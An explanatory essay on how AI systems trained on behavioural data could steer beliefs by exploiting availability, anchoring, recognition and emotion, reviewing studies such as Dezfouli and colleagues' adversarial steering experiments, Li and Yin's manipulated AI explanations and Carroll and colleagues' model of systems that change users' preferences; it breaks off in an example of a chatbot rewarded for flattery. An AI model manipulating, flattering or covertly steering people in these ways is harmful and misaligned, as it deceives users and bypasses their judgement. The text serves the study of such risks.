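# How AI Trained on Behavioural Data Could Exploit Heuristics, Memory Biases and Emotion to Shape Beliefs

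## Mental shortcuts and influence without argument

People judge many questions of fact by signs that usually accompany the truth, such as how easily an example comes to mind or how familiar a claim sounds. Psychologists have studied these shortcuts since the 1970s, and casinos, advertisers and political campaigns have used them. AI systems trained on records of human behaviour could go further by learning which signs persuade people and supplying them whether or not the claims are true.

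Mental shortcuts can lead people to false beliefs without any argument. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people listened to a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it had more men or women. Some groups heard a list on which the men were more famous, and others heard one on which the women were. For every list, people wrongly judged that the sex with the more famous names had more names, although nobody had argued for that conclusion or told them anything false. Famous names are easier to recall, and the listeners took ease of recall as a sign that there were more of them.

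Easy recall served here as a cue, which is something people take as a sign of truth, frequency or importance. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that uses an easily available cue to answer a hard question. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics more neutrally, as efficient mental processes, conscious or not, that ignore part of the information. A memory bias is a systematic distortion in what people remember, how easily they remember it, or how confident they are in the memory. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for AI systems that take human biases into account, lists several. For example, people remember the start and end of a list better than its middle, and questions about an event can change how a person remembers it. Affect is the good or bad feeling attached to an idea, which people can use in place of a judgement about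 it.

Behavioural data are records of what people do (choices, clicks, pauses, ratings, conversations) rather than what they say about themselves. A company that holds these records can find out that a cue influences someone without knowing why.

### Availability and anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman called the shortcut behind the list of names "availability", meaning that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. In another of their tasks, people judged whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with r or to have r as its third letter. Searching memory by first letter is much easier, and most people chose the first position, even for consonants such as r and k that appear more often in the third.

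Ebersole and colleagues repeated the letter task in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and found the same error, with an effect of half a standard deviation, according to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The evidence is weaker for the related ease-of-retrieval effect, the supposed tendency to be swayed by how easy recall feels, apart from what one recalls. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's blog post, argues that publication bias (journals print successes and leave out failures) can fully explain 200 significant results in favour of the effect, and that the only registered replication supports this explanation. So there is good evidence that people misjudge frequencies in the direction that easy recall would predict, but it is much less certain that the feeling of ease itself causes the error.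 The letter task cannot settle this because it measures only people's answers.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a starting number. In the best-known demonstration, experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65, even though they had all seen the number come from a wheel. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

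An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished reasoning, without anyone suggesting a figure. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 2,250 when the sequence began with 8 and 512 when it began with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

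### Why shortcuts usually work

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long objected to the view of the mind that these experiments encouraged. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) complain in *Homo Heuristicus* that virtually every experiment in the tradition was designed to catch people breaking a law of logic or probability, which made heuristics look like faulty mental software. This is a little unfair to Tversky and Kahneman, who called heuristics "quite useful" on their first page. But Gigerenzer's group went on to measure how useful heuristics are, and the results surprised the field.

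One test used a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, for example, the rule checks cues in order of reliability, decides by the first one that separates the cities, and ignores the rest. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, it predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression, the standard statistical method, even though it looked up an average of 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. Regression had fitted the known data better, but part of what it fitted was noise. The results show that ignoring information does not always reduce accuracy, but because the test compared formulas, they do not show how often people follow such a rule.

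People sometimes answer a question by choosing the name they recognise. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. Two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans got it right. The Germans had all heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio, and they chose the name they knew. This sample is too small to prove much, but a larger study they cite fits the pattern. In that study, 50 Turkish students who knew almost nothing about English football forecast 32 cup matches with 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for 54 British students.

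Ignorance can be informative in this way because of how names reach people. Goldstein and Gigerenzer take the example of a university's endowment, which outsiders often cannot look up. Newspapers mention rich universities more often than poor ones, and readers come to recognise the names that newspapers mention often. The newspaper thus links a hidden fact to a feeling in the reader's head. How far one can trust the feeling is a matter of counting. Take all pairs in which a person recognises one item and not the other, let R be the number of pairs in which the recognised item really does rank higher and W the number in which it does not, and the recognition validity is

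R / (R + W).

A validity of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Validity depends on the person's surroundings, not on anything in their head, so Gigerenzer and Brighton insist that no heuristic is good or bad in itself.

Recognition becomes misleading if someone gains control of the newspaper, or of whatever now does its job, and prints names without regard to endowments. Readers will recognise those names as easily as before, and recognition will feel the same, but it will no longer have anything to do with money. Exploiting a heuristic means supplying the cue without what it normally signals. The defence of heuristics and the worry about their abuse both depend on people being right to trust these cues most of the time. If availability and familiarity were worthless guides, people would presumably have stopped following them, and there would be little to exploit.

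People notice some changes in their surroundings. *The Simple Life*, a later set of tests of the recognition heuristic, cites work by Pachur and Hertwig (2006) in which people followed recognition notably less often where it was a poor guide. They still followed it more often than chance, so they had only partly adjusted.

### How far a cue should move a belief

To say that a cue moved someone too far, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved them. Bayes' rule provides it, and its simplest form uses odds:

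odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way, such as the number on the wheel of fortune, has a ratio of 1 and should not change how strongly anyone believes the claim.

Tversky and Kahneman's urn problem illustrates the rule. An urn holds balls of two colours, two thirds of one and one third of the other, and people must judge whether the majority is red or white. A red ball is twice as likely to come from a mostly red urn as from a mostly white one, so each red draw doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white draw halves them. One person draws four red and one white, a surplus of three reds, which gives odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1. Another draws twelve red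 and eight white, a surplus of four, which gives odds of 16 to 1. Most people feel that the first sample is stronger evidence because it is 80% red and the second is only 60% red. They also tend to state odds far less extreme than the correct ones, so they underuse good evidence as well as overusing bad evidence.

Worthless evidence can even lead people to ignore good evidence. In another experiment, people read short descriptions of professionals and judged how likely each was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group knew that 70 of the 100 professionals were engineers, and the other knew that only 30 were. By Bayes' rule, the two groups' odds should have differed by a factor of 5.44, but their answers hardly differed. One description, of a married man of high ability whose colleagues liked him, was meant to contain no clue to his profession. Both groups gave him a 50% chance of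 being an engineer, although they had correctly answered 70% and 30% when given no description.

The rule can also be used to measure the effect of exploitation. In an invented example, 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones sound familiar to a reader. Familiarity then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the reader is right to multiply the odds that a claim is true by four when it sounds familiar. Someone then repeats false claims until half of those that used to sound new sound familiar. Now 60% of false claims sound familiar, and the ratio falls to 80/60, or about 1.33. A reader who hasn't noticed the change keeps multiplying by four. Experiments on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer after encountering it before, suggest that this example is plausible.

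### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

Much influence is harmless, including some that uses the same cues as harmful influence. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes kinds of influence with digital technology in mind. Direct persuasion is open argument for a conclusion, which the listener can recognise and assess. Deception causes someone to hold a false belief. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define it, changes the setting of a choice so that behaviour shifts predictably, without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria nudges its customers when it puts some dishes at eye level.

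Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It usually exploits some weakness in how the person decides, and it works better the more closely it is tailored to that person, but only the hiddenness is essential. They illustrate this with two groups of friends. The first group parades martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. This is temptation, which the person can recognise and resist. The second group wants the person to stay sober, and quietly posts articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The articles are accurate and the person would approve of the resulting decision, but Susser and colleagues still count this as manipulation because the friends' plan influenced the decision without the person noticing. On this view true statements can manipulate, so checking an AI system's statements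 for factual accuracy would not catch this kind of manipulation.

Sunstein rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He asks what exactly would have to be in the open, and whether a government that prints gruesome pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues raise two objections, both of which seem fair. The first is that anyone can guess why the pictures are there, and the influence would be hidden only if, say, the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for them. The second is that "sufficiently" involves a value judgement that the definition does not explain.

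The two accounts differ over AI in at least two ways. The first concerns disclosure. A chatbot might announce that it flatters its users to keep them talking. If the users understand this, the influence is no longer hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have to stop calling it manipulation. Sunstein could still call it manipulation if the flattery bypassed users' reflection. The second concerns intention, because a system trained on clicks may develop a hidden form of influence that no one planned. Susser and colleagues partly cover such cases with the broader term "manipulative practices", which means strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The question then becomes what the operator should have foreseen. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary of manipulation and lawmakers set their own, but for most purposes it is enough to define it loosely as influence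 that works by bypassing a person's judgement, often unnoticed.

### Changing a choice and changing a belief

A person can act differently without believing anything new. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber kept drivers on the road. A driver who tried to log off might see a message saying they were only $10 away from earning $330. The target was arbitrary, and a driver could carry on without changing any opinion about the job. Uber also showed drivers maps of demand that mixed current figures with predictions, and a driver who trusted such a map could well form a false belief about where passengers were. The two cases may look identical in Uber's records, because the driver kept driving in both.

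*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article by academics on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a similar complaint about recommender systems, the programs that pick what people see online. Designers use the word "preferences" for what people tend to do, but a recovering alcoholic who looks at an offer of drinks may strongly wish not to drink. The system receives the same data whether a recommendation changes someone's behaviour by informing them, by briefly altering their mood, or by changing what they want.

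Evidence about choices is plentiful because computers log choices. It supports a conclusion about beliefs only when researchers have also asked people what they think, preferably with some incentive to answer honestly. The wheel-of-fortune experiment meets this standard fairly well, because people stated an estimate and the effect persisted when they were paid for accuracy. An experiment that records only which button people click more often cannot support a conclusion about beliefs, however large the effect.

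### The steps of the process

An operator collects behavioural data and uses them to train a learner model, which predicts what a person will do next. A second model, the adversary, searches for inputs that push the learner model's predictions towards a target, and the operator then tries those inputs on real people. Alternatively, the operator can use reinforcement learning to reward a chatbot directly for replies that bring about the desired result. Both methods present the person with a cue, which may be a selected example, a repeated claim, a suggested memory, an aroused emotion or a leading question, and the person mistakes the cue for the fact it normally signals. The person's next actions are then added to the data.

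## From behavioural records to inputs that steer people

To steer people systematically, an operator needs a model that predicts how they will respond to inputs they haven't seen. Researchers have trained such models on as little as eight minutes of button presses per person. In at least two studies, they then used a model to search for inputs that would push new participants towards a chosen target, and on average the inputs worked.

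### Predicting the next action

In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues asked 101 people to choose repeatedly between two buttons. About two thirds of the participants had depression or bipolar disorder. Either button could produce a chocolate or a cracker. In each 40-second block, one button produced a snack more often, and participants had to find out which. Each person's record is a sequence such as "left, nothing; left, chocolate; right, nothing".

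The team trained a recurrent neural network on these records. A network of this kind carries a summary of earlier inputs forward from one step to the next. On each trial it takes in the person's last action and the resulting reward, updates its summary, and outputs a probability for each button. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts:

L = −Σ log π(action taken).

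Here π(action taken) is the probability that the network gave to the button the person then pressed, and the sum runs over all trials and all people. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than an even split. Participants don't have to explain their choices, because each new action shows how good the last prediction was.

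Older models of choice build in assumptions about how people learn. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and raises it whenever the action brings a reward, so it predicts that people will tend to press a button again after it pays off. The healthy and the depressed participants did the opposite, and no setting of the standard Q-learning model could reproduce this. The recurrent network reproduced it without any special adjustment. It also predicted the choices of people whose data it was not trained on better than all the rival models, including two that allowed a reward to make repetition less likely. This suggests that a flexible model can learn habits its designers did not anticipate.

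But a flexible network can also fit noise, as regression did in the tests of take-the-best. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues guarded against this by stopping training early and always testing the network on a person whose data it had not been trained on.

### Centaur

A network trained on one button task cannot predict behaviour in a different kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to remove this limit with Centaur, a large language model (LLM) that predicts people's choices in any experiment that can be described in words. They made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments they had transcribed into text. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each transcript gives the instructions and then everything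 one participant saw and did, in order.

The team used essentially the same loss as above but computed it only on the words that record a human response, so Centaur learned to predict what participants do rather than how psychologists phrase their instructions. The team left Llama's original weights unchanged and trained a set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

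In the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and had it predict the responses of the rest. Its average loss per response was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had developed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the response the person actually made. The improvement is moderate, but Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. Some of the remaining error is presumably randomness that no model could predict.

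Predictions in new situations matter more for steering, because an adversary works by putting people in situations that the records may not contain. Psych-101 includes an experiment about spaceships that search for treasure. When the story was changed to magic carpets, Centaur still predicted people's choices, with a loss of 0.51 against 0.61 for the specialised model. In an experiment with three options, when the most similar one in its training had two, Centaur's loss was 0.42 and the specialised model's was 0.98. On logic questions, which the team had deliberately left out of Psych-101, Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

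Centaur's developers also used it to work out which mental shortcut people were using. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The team used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation, which was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The team then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule predicted badly. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert had endorsed it. A weighted mixture of counting and take-the-best, which follows the most reliable expert who rated the products differently, fitted the data as well as Centaur did. It scored 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the original rule, on a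 scale where lower is better. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a good predictor from scratch. An operator with a general model might therefore need little new data to find out which cues people rely on in a particular setting.

Binz and colleagues propose that researchers use Centaur to find the experimental designs with the largest effects. This would be a search for the inputs that change behaviour most, and an operator who wanted to sell something could run much the same search. In *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, an article by his institute, Helmholtz Munich, Binz says it is key that such systems remain transparent and controllable.

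### What Centaur's critics found

A model can predict people well and still behave quite unlike them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, illustrate this with a task in which one of two options pays off more often until the odds swap halfway through. Most people notice after a few trials and switch. A crude model that usually repeats the last choice will predict such a person correctly on nearly every trial, because people mostly repeat their last choice and the model sees each real choice before predicting the next. But when the model runs on its own, it bases each choice on its own last one, so it may stay with the wrong option indefinitely.

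Centaur showed a milder form of this weakness. After the odds swapped, it shifted only weakly towards the newly better option, and in some runs it never shifted. Llama without the extra training predicted the data less well but shifted more as it should. The data in this test came from a simulated learner rather than from people, though people and animals are known to reverse their choices in such tasks. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not part of Psych-101, people must work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and imitating people on this test.

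Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run on its own, and they judged it more favourably. They used the horizon task, in which people choose between two options either once or six times and have more reason to explore when they have six choices. Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8, and the team found a similar amount of exploration in both. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the same task and found that its behaviour hardly depended on how many choices remained. The two groups measured different things, and similar total scores can come from different patterns of choice, but that does not fully explain why they disagree about exploration.

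Another possibility is that Centaur predicts answers without properly understanding the questions. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that its fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. They changed multiple-choice questions from its training to include the instruction "Please choose option A", which a model that understood the task would follow. Interviewed for Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compared Centaur to an overprepared student who learns tricks for guessing the answers, which nobody notices if the exam resembles the practice questions. Similarly, a model's test score will be too high if its training and test data share shortcuts.

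Several critics object to Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that one cannot infer human-like thinking from human-like answers. These objections seem right, but they would matter little to an operator who only wants to know what people will do. Critics quoted in a news story in Science (2025) raised the more practical problem that Centaur recalls more digits than people do and responds with superhuman reaction times. An adversary that practised on a model with such a good memory might choose inputs that depend on details real people would forget.

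### Training an adversary

The loss formula also shows how to turn a predictor into a tool for steering people. In training, the operator adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the action the person took. To steer someone, the operator keeps the model fixed and changes the input until the model gives a high probability to the action the operator wants.

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (PNAS, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed that behavioural records could be used to train an AI to steer people's choices. They first trained a recurrent network, the learner model, on records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They then froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train the adversary, which decided what the learner model saw next or which of its actions brought rewards. The adversary earned points whenever the learner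 model did what the researchers wanted.

Because one input can affect every later choice, the adversary had to learn whole sequences of inputs, which takes a lot of training. For their first experiment, the researchers tried 18 combinations of training settings, each for up to 900,000 rounds, and tested each candidate adversary against the learner model 2,000 times. They considered it impractical to train on people directly because people respond slowly and the method needs so many examples. This obstacle is much smaller for a company whose chatbot already has millions of users.

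In the experiments with people, the learner model no longer made choices itself. It took in each choice the person made and updated its summary of their history, which the adversary used to decide on the next reward or the next thing to show. Dezfouli and colleagues call this version "closed-loop". They also built an "open-loop" adversary, which receives no information about the person's responses and has to plan a sequence that works on people in general.

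The learner models were tiny by current standards. Dezfouli and colleagues report in a supplement that their networks had three to ten cells, the units that carry the summary forward.

### Hiding rewards

In the first experiment, people chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant a reward, worth one cent, and a sad face meant none. Before each choice the adversary decided whether the left square would pay and whether the right square would pay, and participants saw only the result for the square they chose. The researchers picked one square in advance as the target. Over 100 trials, the adversary had to solve the following problem:

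maximise the expected number of times the person chooses the target,

subject to exactly 25 rewards on the target and 25 on the other square.

This budget gave each square 25 rewards, so the adversary could influence people only through timing. Without the budget, the adversary could have put every reward on the target, and people would have been right to prefer it. The task program enforced the budget by giving a square no more rewards once it had received 25, and by placing any rewards left over near the end on the remaining trials.

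The researchers trained the learner model on earlier data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These participants chose the target 70% of the time. The researchers compared this with the 50% one might expect if people responded only to the number of rewards on each square. The result is good evidence that the adversary could steer people. But no group received rewards in random order or on a simple schedule designed by a person, so the study does not show how much better the adversary was than a cruder method, such as placing most of the target's rewards early.

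Dezfouli and colleagues examined the adversary's strategy in simulated games against the learner model. In one, the adversary first rewarded the target continuously until the learner model was choosing it regularly. It then "burned" the other square's rewards, as the researchers call it, by using them up on trials where the learner model was unlikely to choose that square and so would not see them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and made little difference to the choices. When the learner model did try the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to draw it back to the target.

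An invented example shows how much burning can distort what a person sees. Suppose that someone already chooses the target 80% of the time, and that the adversary places all 25 of each square's rewards on trials where this is true. The person will see about 20 of the target's rewards but only about 5 of the other square's. Both squares have the same number of rewards, but to this person the target seems to have produced four times as many. The person therefore chooses the target more often and misses even more of the other square's rewards.

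In another simulated game, the learner model tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success. The adversary assigned a reward to the other square right after each such attempt, when the learner model was about to leave it. A reward is normally a sign that an option is worth choosing again, and people who follow it usually do well. Here the adversary controlled which rewards the participants saw, much as a newspaper controls which names its readers recognise. Given what the participants had seen, their preference for the target was not obviously foolish.

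### Why an adversary needs the right model

Dezfouli and colleagues had first tried their method on a computer program that used Q-learning. Without being told how the program worked, the adversary made it choose the target on 73.4% of trials, about as often as a method from an earlier competition had. The adversary's tactics differed from those it later used against the human-trained model. In the first half, a few rewards on the target kept the program choosing it 70 to 80% of the time, as long as the other square gave none. Towards the end, the adversary used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target more often to make up for any of those the program found.

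The researchers then tested each adversary against the learner model that the other had trained on. The adversary trained on human data got the Q-learning model to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and the adversary trained on Q-learning got the human-trained model to do so 58.1% of the time. Against the learner models they had trained on, the adversaries had achieved 73.8% and 76.4%. All four figures come from simulations.

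| Adversary trained on | Simulated opponent: Q-learning model | Simulated opponent: human-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Human data | 55.2% | 76.4% |

A likely reason is that each adversary relied on habits that the other kind of learner does not have. Q-learning adjusts its estimates only after a result and has no separate tendency to alternate between the squares, so tricks that depend on alternation have little effect on it. People may need more frequent rewards to keep choosing the target than the Q-learning adversary had learned to give.

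Most of the influence therefore disappeared when the model was wrong. This is mildly reassuring, because it means an operator cannot simply reuse an adversary from one setting in any other. But people differ much less from each other than they do from Q-learning, and the adversary did work on 157 strangers, knowing only their choices during the task. Whether personal data would have made it more effective is a separate question.

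### Mistakes and trust

In the second experiment, the adversary controlled what people saw rather than what they earned. Participants watched a series of 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for "go" shapes but not for "no-go" shapes, which made up 10% of the total. The adversary could change the order of the shapes but not the number of each. It was open-loop, meaning it received no information about participants' responses.

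People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random order. The increase of 2.2 errors is small in a task with 350 trials, though it is a 23% rise. The researchers had trained the learner model on data from 770 people and tested the adversary on 139. They included only participants who made fewer than 32 errors, so the result applies to people who were paying reasonable attention. The effect is easier to interpret than in the experiment with the squares because this experiment compared results under the adversary with those of real people under ordinary conditions.

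The adversary put more no-go shapes towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes on them. It could not put them all there, because seeing them so often would have kept people alert. A fixed sequence like this works without monitoring the individual, so rules that only restrict tracking would not prevent it.

The third experiment was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with a partner, the trustee. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary, playing the trustee, returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 232 people who had played against a trustee that repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment, so an adversary trained to earn money had to return enough to attract investments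 without giving away all the profit.

One adversary, tested on 209 people, aimed to earn as much as possible. It repaid a large share at first, then cut repayments sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments. It earned significantly more than the random trustee.

Another adversary, tested on 155 people, aimed to equalise the two players' total earnings. It too made high repayments early to build trust. It needed trust because no repayment can equalise a round in which the participant invests fewer than 5 units. Someone who invests 4 keeps 16, while the trustee has only 12 even if it returns nothing. The adversary then adjusted its repayments to the size of each investment. When a participant invested 10 units, for example, it returned around 30% of the resulting 30, which left each player with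 about 20. The adversary achieved a smaller gap in earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary.

The same method can thus make people richer or poorer, depending on the goal someone gives it. The two adversaries may also have looked alike to participants in the first few rounds, since both started with generous repayments.

### Choices and beliefs

These experiments measured choices, errors and investments, but did not ask participants what they believed. Someone who kept choosing the left square may have believed it paid better, or may have formed a habit. People who pressed the space bar at a no-go shape presumably did not believe it was a go shape. The trust game comes closest to measuring belief, because people who invest more probably expect more back, but they may also invest to return a favour or because they enjoy the risk.

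It is also uncertain which mental shortcuts the adversaries exploited. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the tendencies captured by the learner model are a kind of generalisation of the cognitive biases that psychologists have named, but they leave the exact relationship to future research. The experiments cannot distinguish between several explanations for the choices. The early rewards may have worked like an anchor, rewards on the target may have come to mind more easily than rewards on the other square, or people may simply have learned from reward.

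### Manipulated explanations

A later experiment came closer to measuring belief, because it asked people for judgements of fact. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin asked participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each judgement, participants saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the recommendation.

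Li and Yin first recorded how people responded to an AI's recommendations and explanations. They recruited 42 to 80 people per task, each of whom made 15 decisions, and trained a small neural network to predict those decisions. It was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. This was accurate enough to be useful for steering people, although one might predict the decisions nearly as well by guessing that people always accept the AI's advice.

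The researchers then kept the network fixed and searched for explanations that would make a target decision more likely. If x stands for the case, m for the AI's recommendation and e for the explanation, the search was for the e that solves

minimise −log π(target decision | x, m, e), subject to: the scores in e add up to a total that supports m.

This is the loss from the start of the section, with the target replacing the action taken. The search began with random scores and repeatedly adjusted them slightly to reduce the loss. It did not use the AI system that had made the recommendation. An explanation normally gives some information about how an AI reached its conclusion, but these scores showed only what was likely to influence the reader. The condition on the total kept the explanation from visibly contradicting the recommendation.

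In the hostile version of the experiment, the goal was to make people's decisions unfair to particular groups. For the task about defendants, the target was "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one. Control groups saw the same AI recommendations with explanations from LIME or SHAP, two standard methods. Participants who saw the manipulated explanations made significantly more unfair decisions about income and reoffending, measured by the difference in false positives between the groups being judged (wrongly predicting a high income, or that someone would reoffend). In the task about biased text, the greater unfairness appeared in false negatives. The result for toxic text was only marginally significant.

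Most participants apparently noticed nothing odd, since they rated the manipulated explanations about as transparent, useful and easy to understand as the standard ones. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw LIME explanations trusted the AI significantly more. These ratings are only an indirect test, because someone can find an explanation useful and still suspect it. With 60 to 90 people per group, the study could also have missed real differences. A better test would have told participants that some explanations might be manipulated and asked them to identify which ones.

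Li and Yin also tried the method for a good purpose. They statistically combined people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendations, then searched for explanations that would lead people to the combined answer. Participants became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Susser and colleagues would presumably still call this manipulation because the influence was hidden, as they do when friends quietly post accurate articles about alcohol. Unlike the articles, the explanations were also deceptive, because their scores were presented as showing how the AI reached its recommendation when they had been chosen to steer people.

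This is better evidence about belief than the experiments with squares and shapes, because participants stated what they thought was true and could earn a $1 bonus if they were right more than 85% of the time. Still, the bonus was a weak incentive in the task about defendants, where even the AI was right only 62% of the time. The experiment also recorded each judgement only once, immediately after the participant saw the explanation, so it cannot show whether any change in opinion about black defendants or women's incomes outlasted the task.

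### Inputs outside the records

An adversary can fail because its learner model was trained on few or no examples of the inputs the adversary chooses. The model in the trust game, for example, was trained on data from people whose trustee repaid at random. A random trustee opens with five repayments of 75% or more about 1% of the time, so only two or three of the 232 people in the training data would have seen this. If an adversary opened that way, the model's prediction for the sixth round would be little more than a guess.

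The search makes this problem worse. An adversary that tries thousands of inputs will settle on those with the largest predicted effect, and the model will have overestimated the effect of some of them. Adversaries should therefore do worse against people than against their models, and they did. In the task with two squares, the adversary achieved 76.4% in simulation and 70% with people, and in the trust game both adversaries did slightly worse with people. Dezfouli and colleagues note that differences between the people in training and the people in the test may explain part of the gap. They used small networks to limit the problem.

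As a remedy, they also suggest trying the inputs on people, retraining the learner model on the results, and repeating. They conjecture that this will often converge on the desired behaviour, but did not test it in these experiments. If it works, unfamiliar inputs would only temporarily hinder an operator who can keep experimenting on the same population.

Language models give an adversary many more inputs to choose from. In the task with two squares, the adversary had four options on each trial, because each square could either carry a reward or not. Centaur accepts any experiment written as text, so an adversary could try different stories, wordings and examples, most of them unlike anything in Psych-101. If Liu and Ding are right that Centaur relies on shortcuts, a search would probably find wordings that change its predictions without affecting people. Centaur's weakness when it runs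 on its own is also a problem, because the adversary practises against simulated choices rather than real ones.

Researchers have begun to use Centaur for searches of this general kind, though to develop theories rather than to steer anyone. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes how recent versions can simulate a chosen type of participant from demographic details and questionnaire scores, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran 50 experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants who completed about 96 trials. The whole run produced roughly 120,000 choices and took about 24 hours on one processor. The researchers then checked the resulting theories against ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can apply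 to humans. Because such simulations need little computing, an operator looking for persuasive inputs could use them to narrow down the candidates, but would still have to test the best ones on people.

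## How rewarding user approval can teach exploitation

Researchers picked the targets for the adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained offline, but a chatbot can learn to exploit people without anyone picking such a target. Developers reward chatbots for replies that users like, and users sometimes like replies that mislead them, such as flattery and false reassurance. Training then favours those replies too, even if the developer only wanted satisfied customers.

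### When the reward depends on the user

Developers usually treat a user's preferences as a fixed standard for judging the system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their model a person has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. A system that learns from the person's reactions as they occur has the following goal:

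maximise the expected sum of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all steps.

Here, s is the current situation, a is the system's action, s′ is the situation that follows, and R_θ is the reward that a person in state θ gives. The system can increase the sum by doing what the person already likes, or by changing the person so that they give higher rewards.

In the main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so the first one earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each later one earns +100. If doing nothing earns 0, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and longer periods earn more. By this measure, the best policy is to convert Bob, although he would have objected beforehand.

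Ordinary approval ratings can have the same effect. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An accurate reply points out the flaw, and a flattering reply praises the plan. One flattering reply is enough to convince the user that the plan is good. The chances of a thumbs-up are as follows:

| User's belief | Accurate reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
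| Unsure about the plan | 70% | 60% |
| Convinced the plan is good | 40% | 90% |

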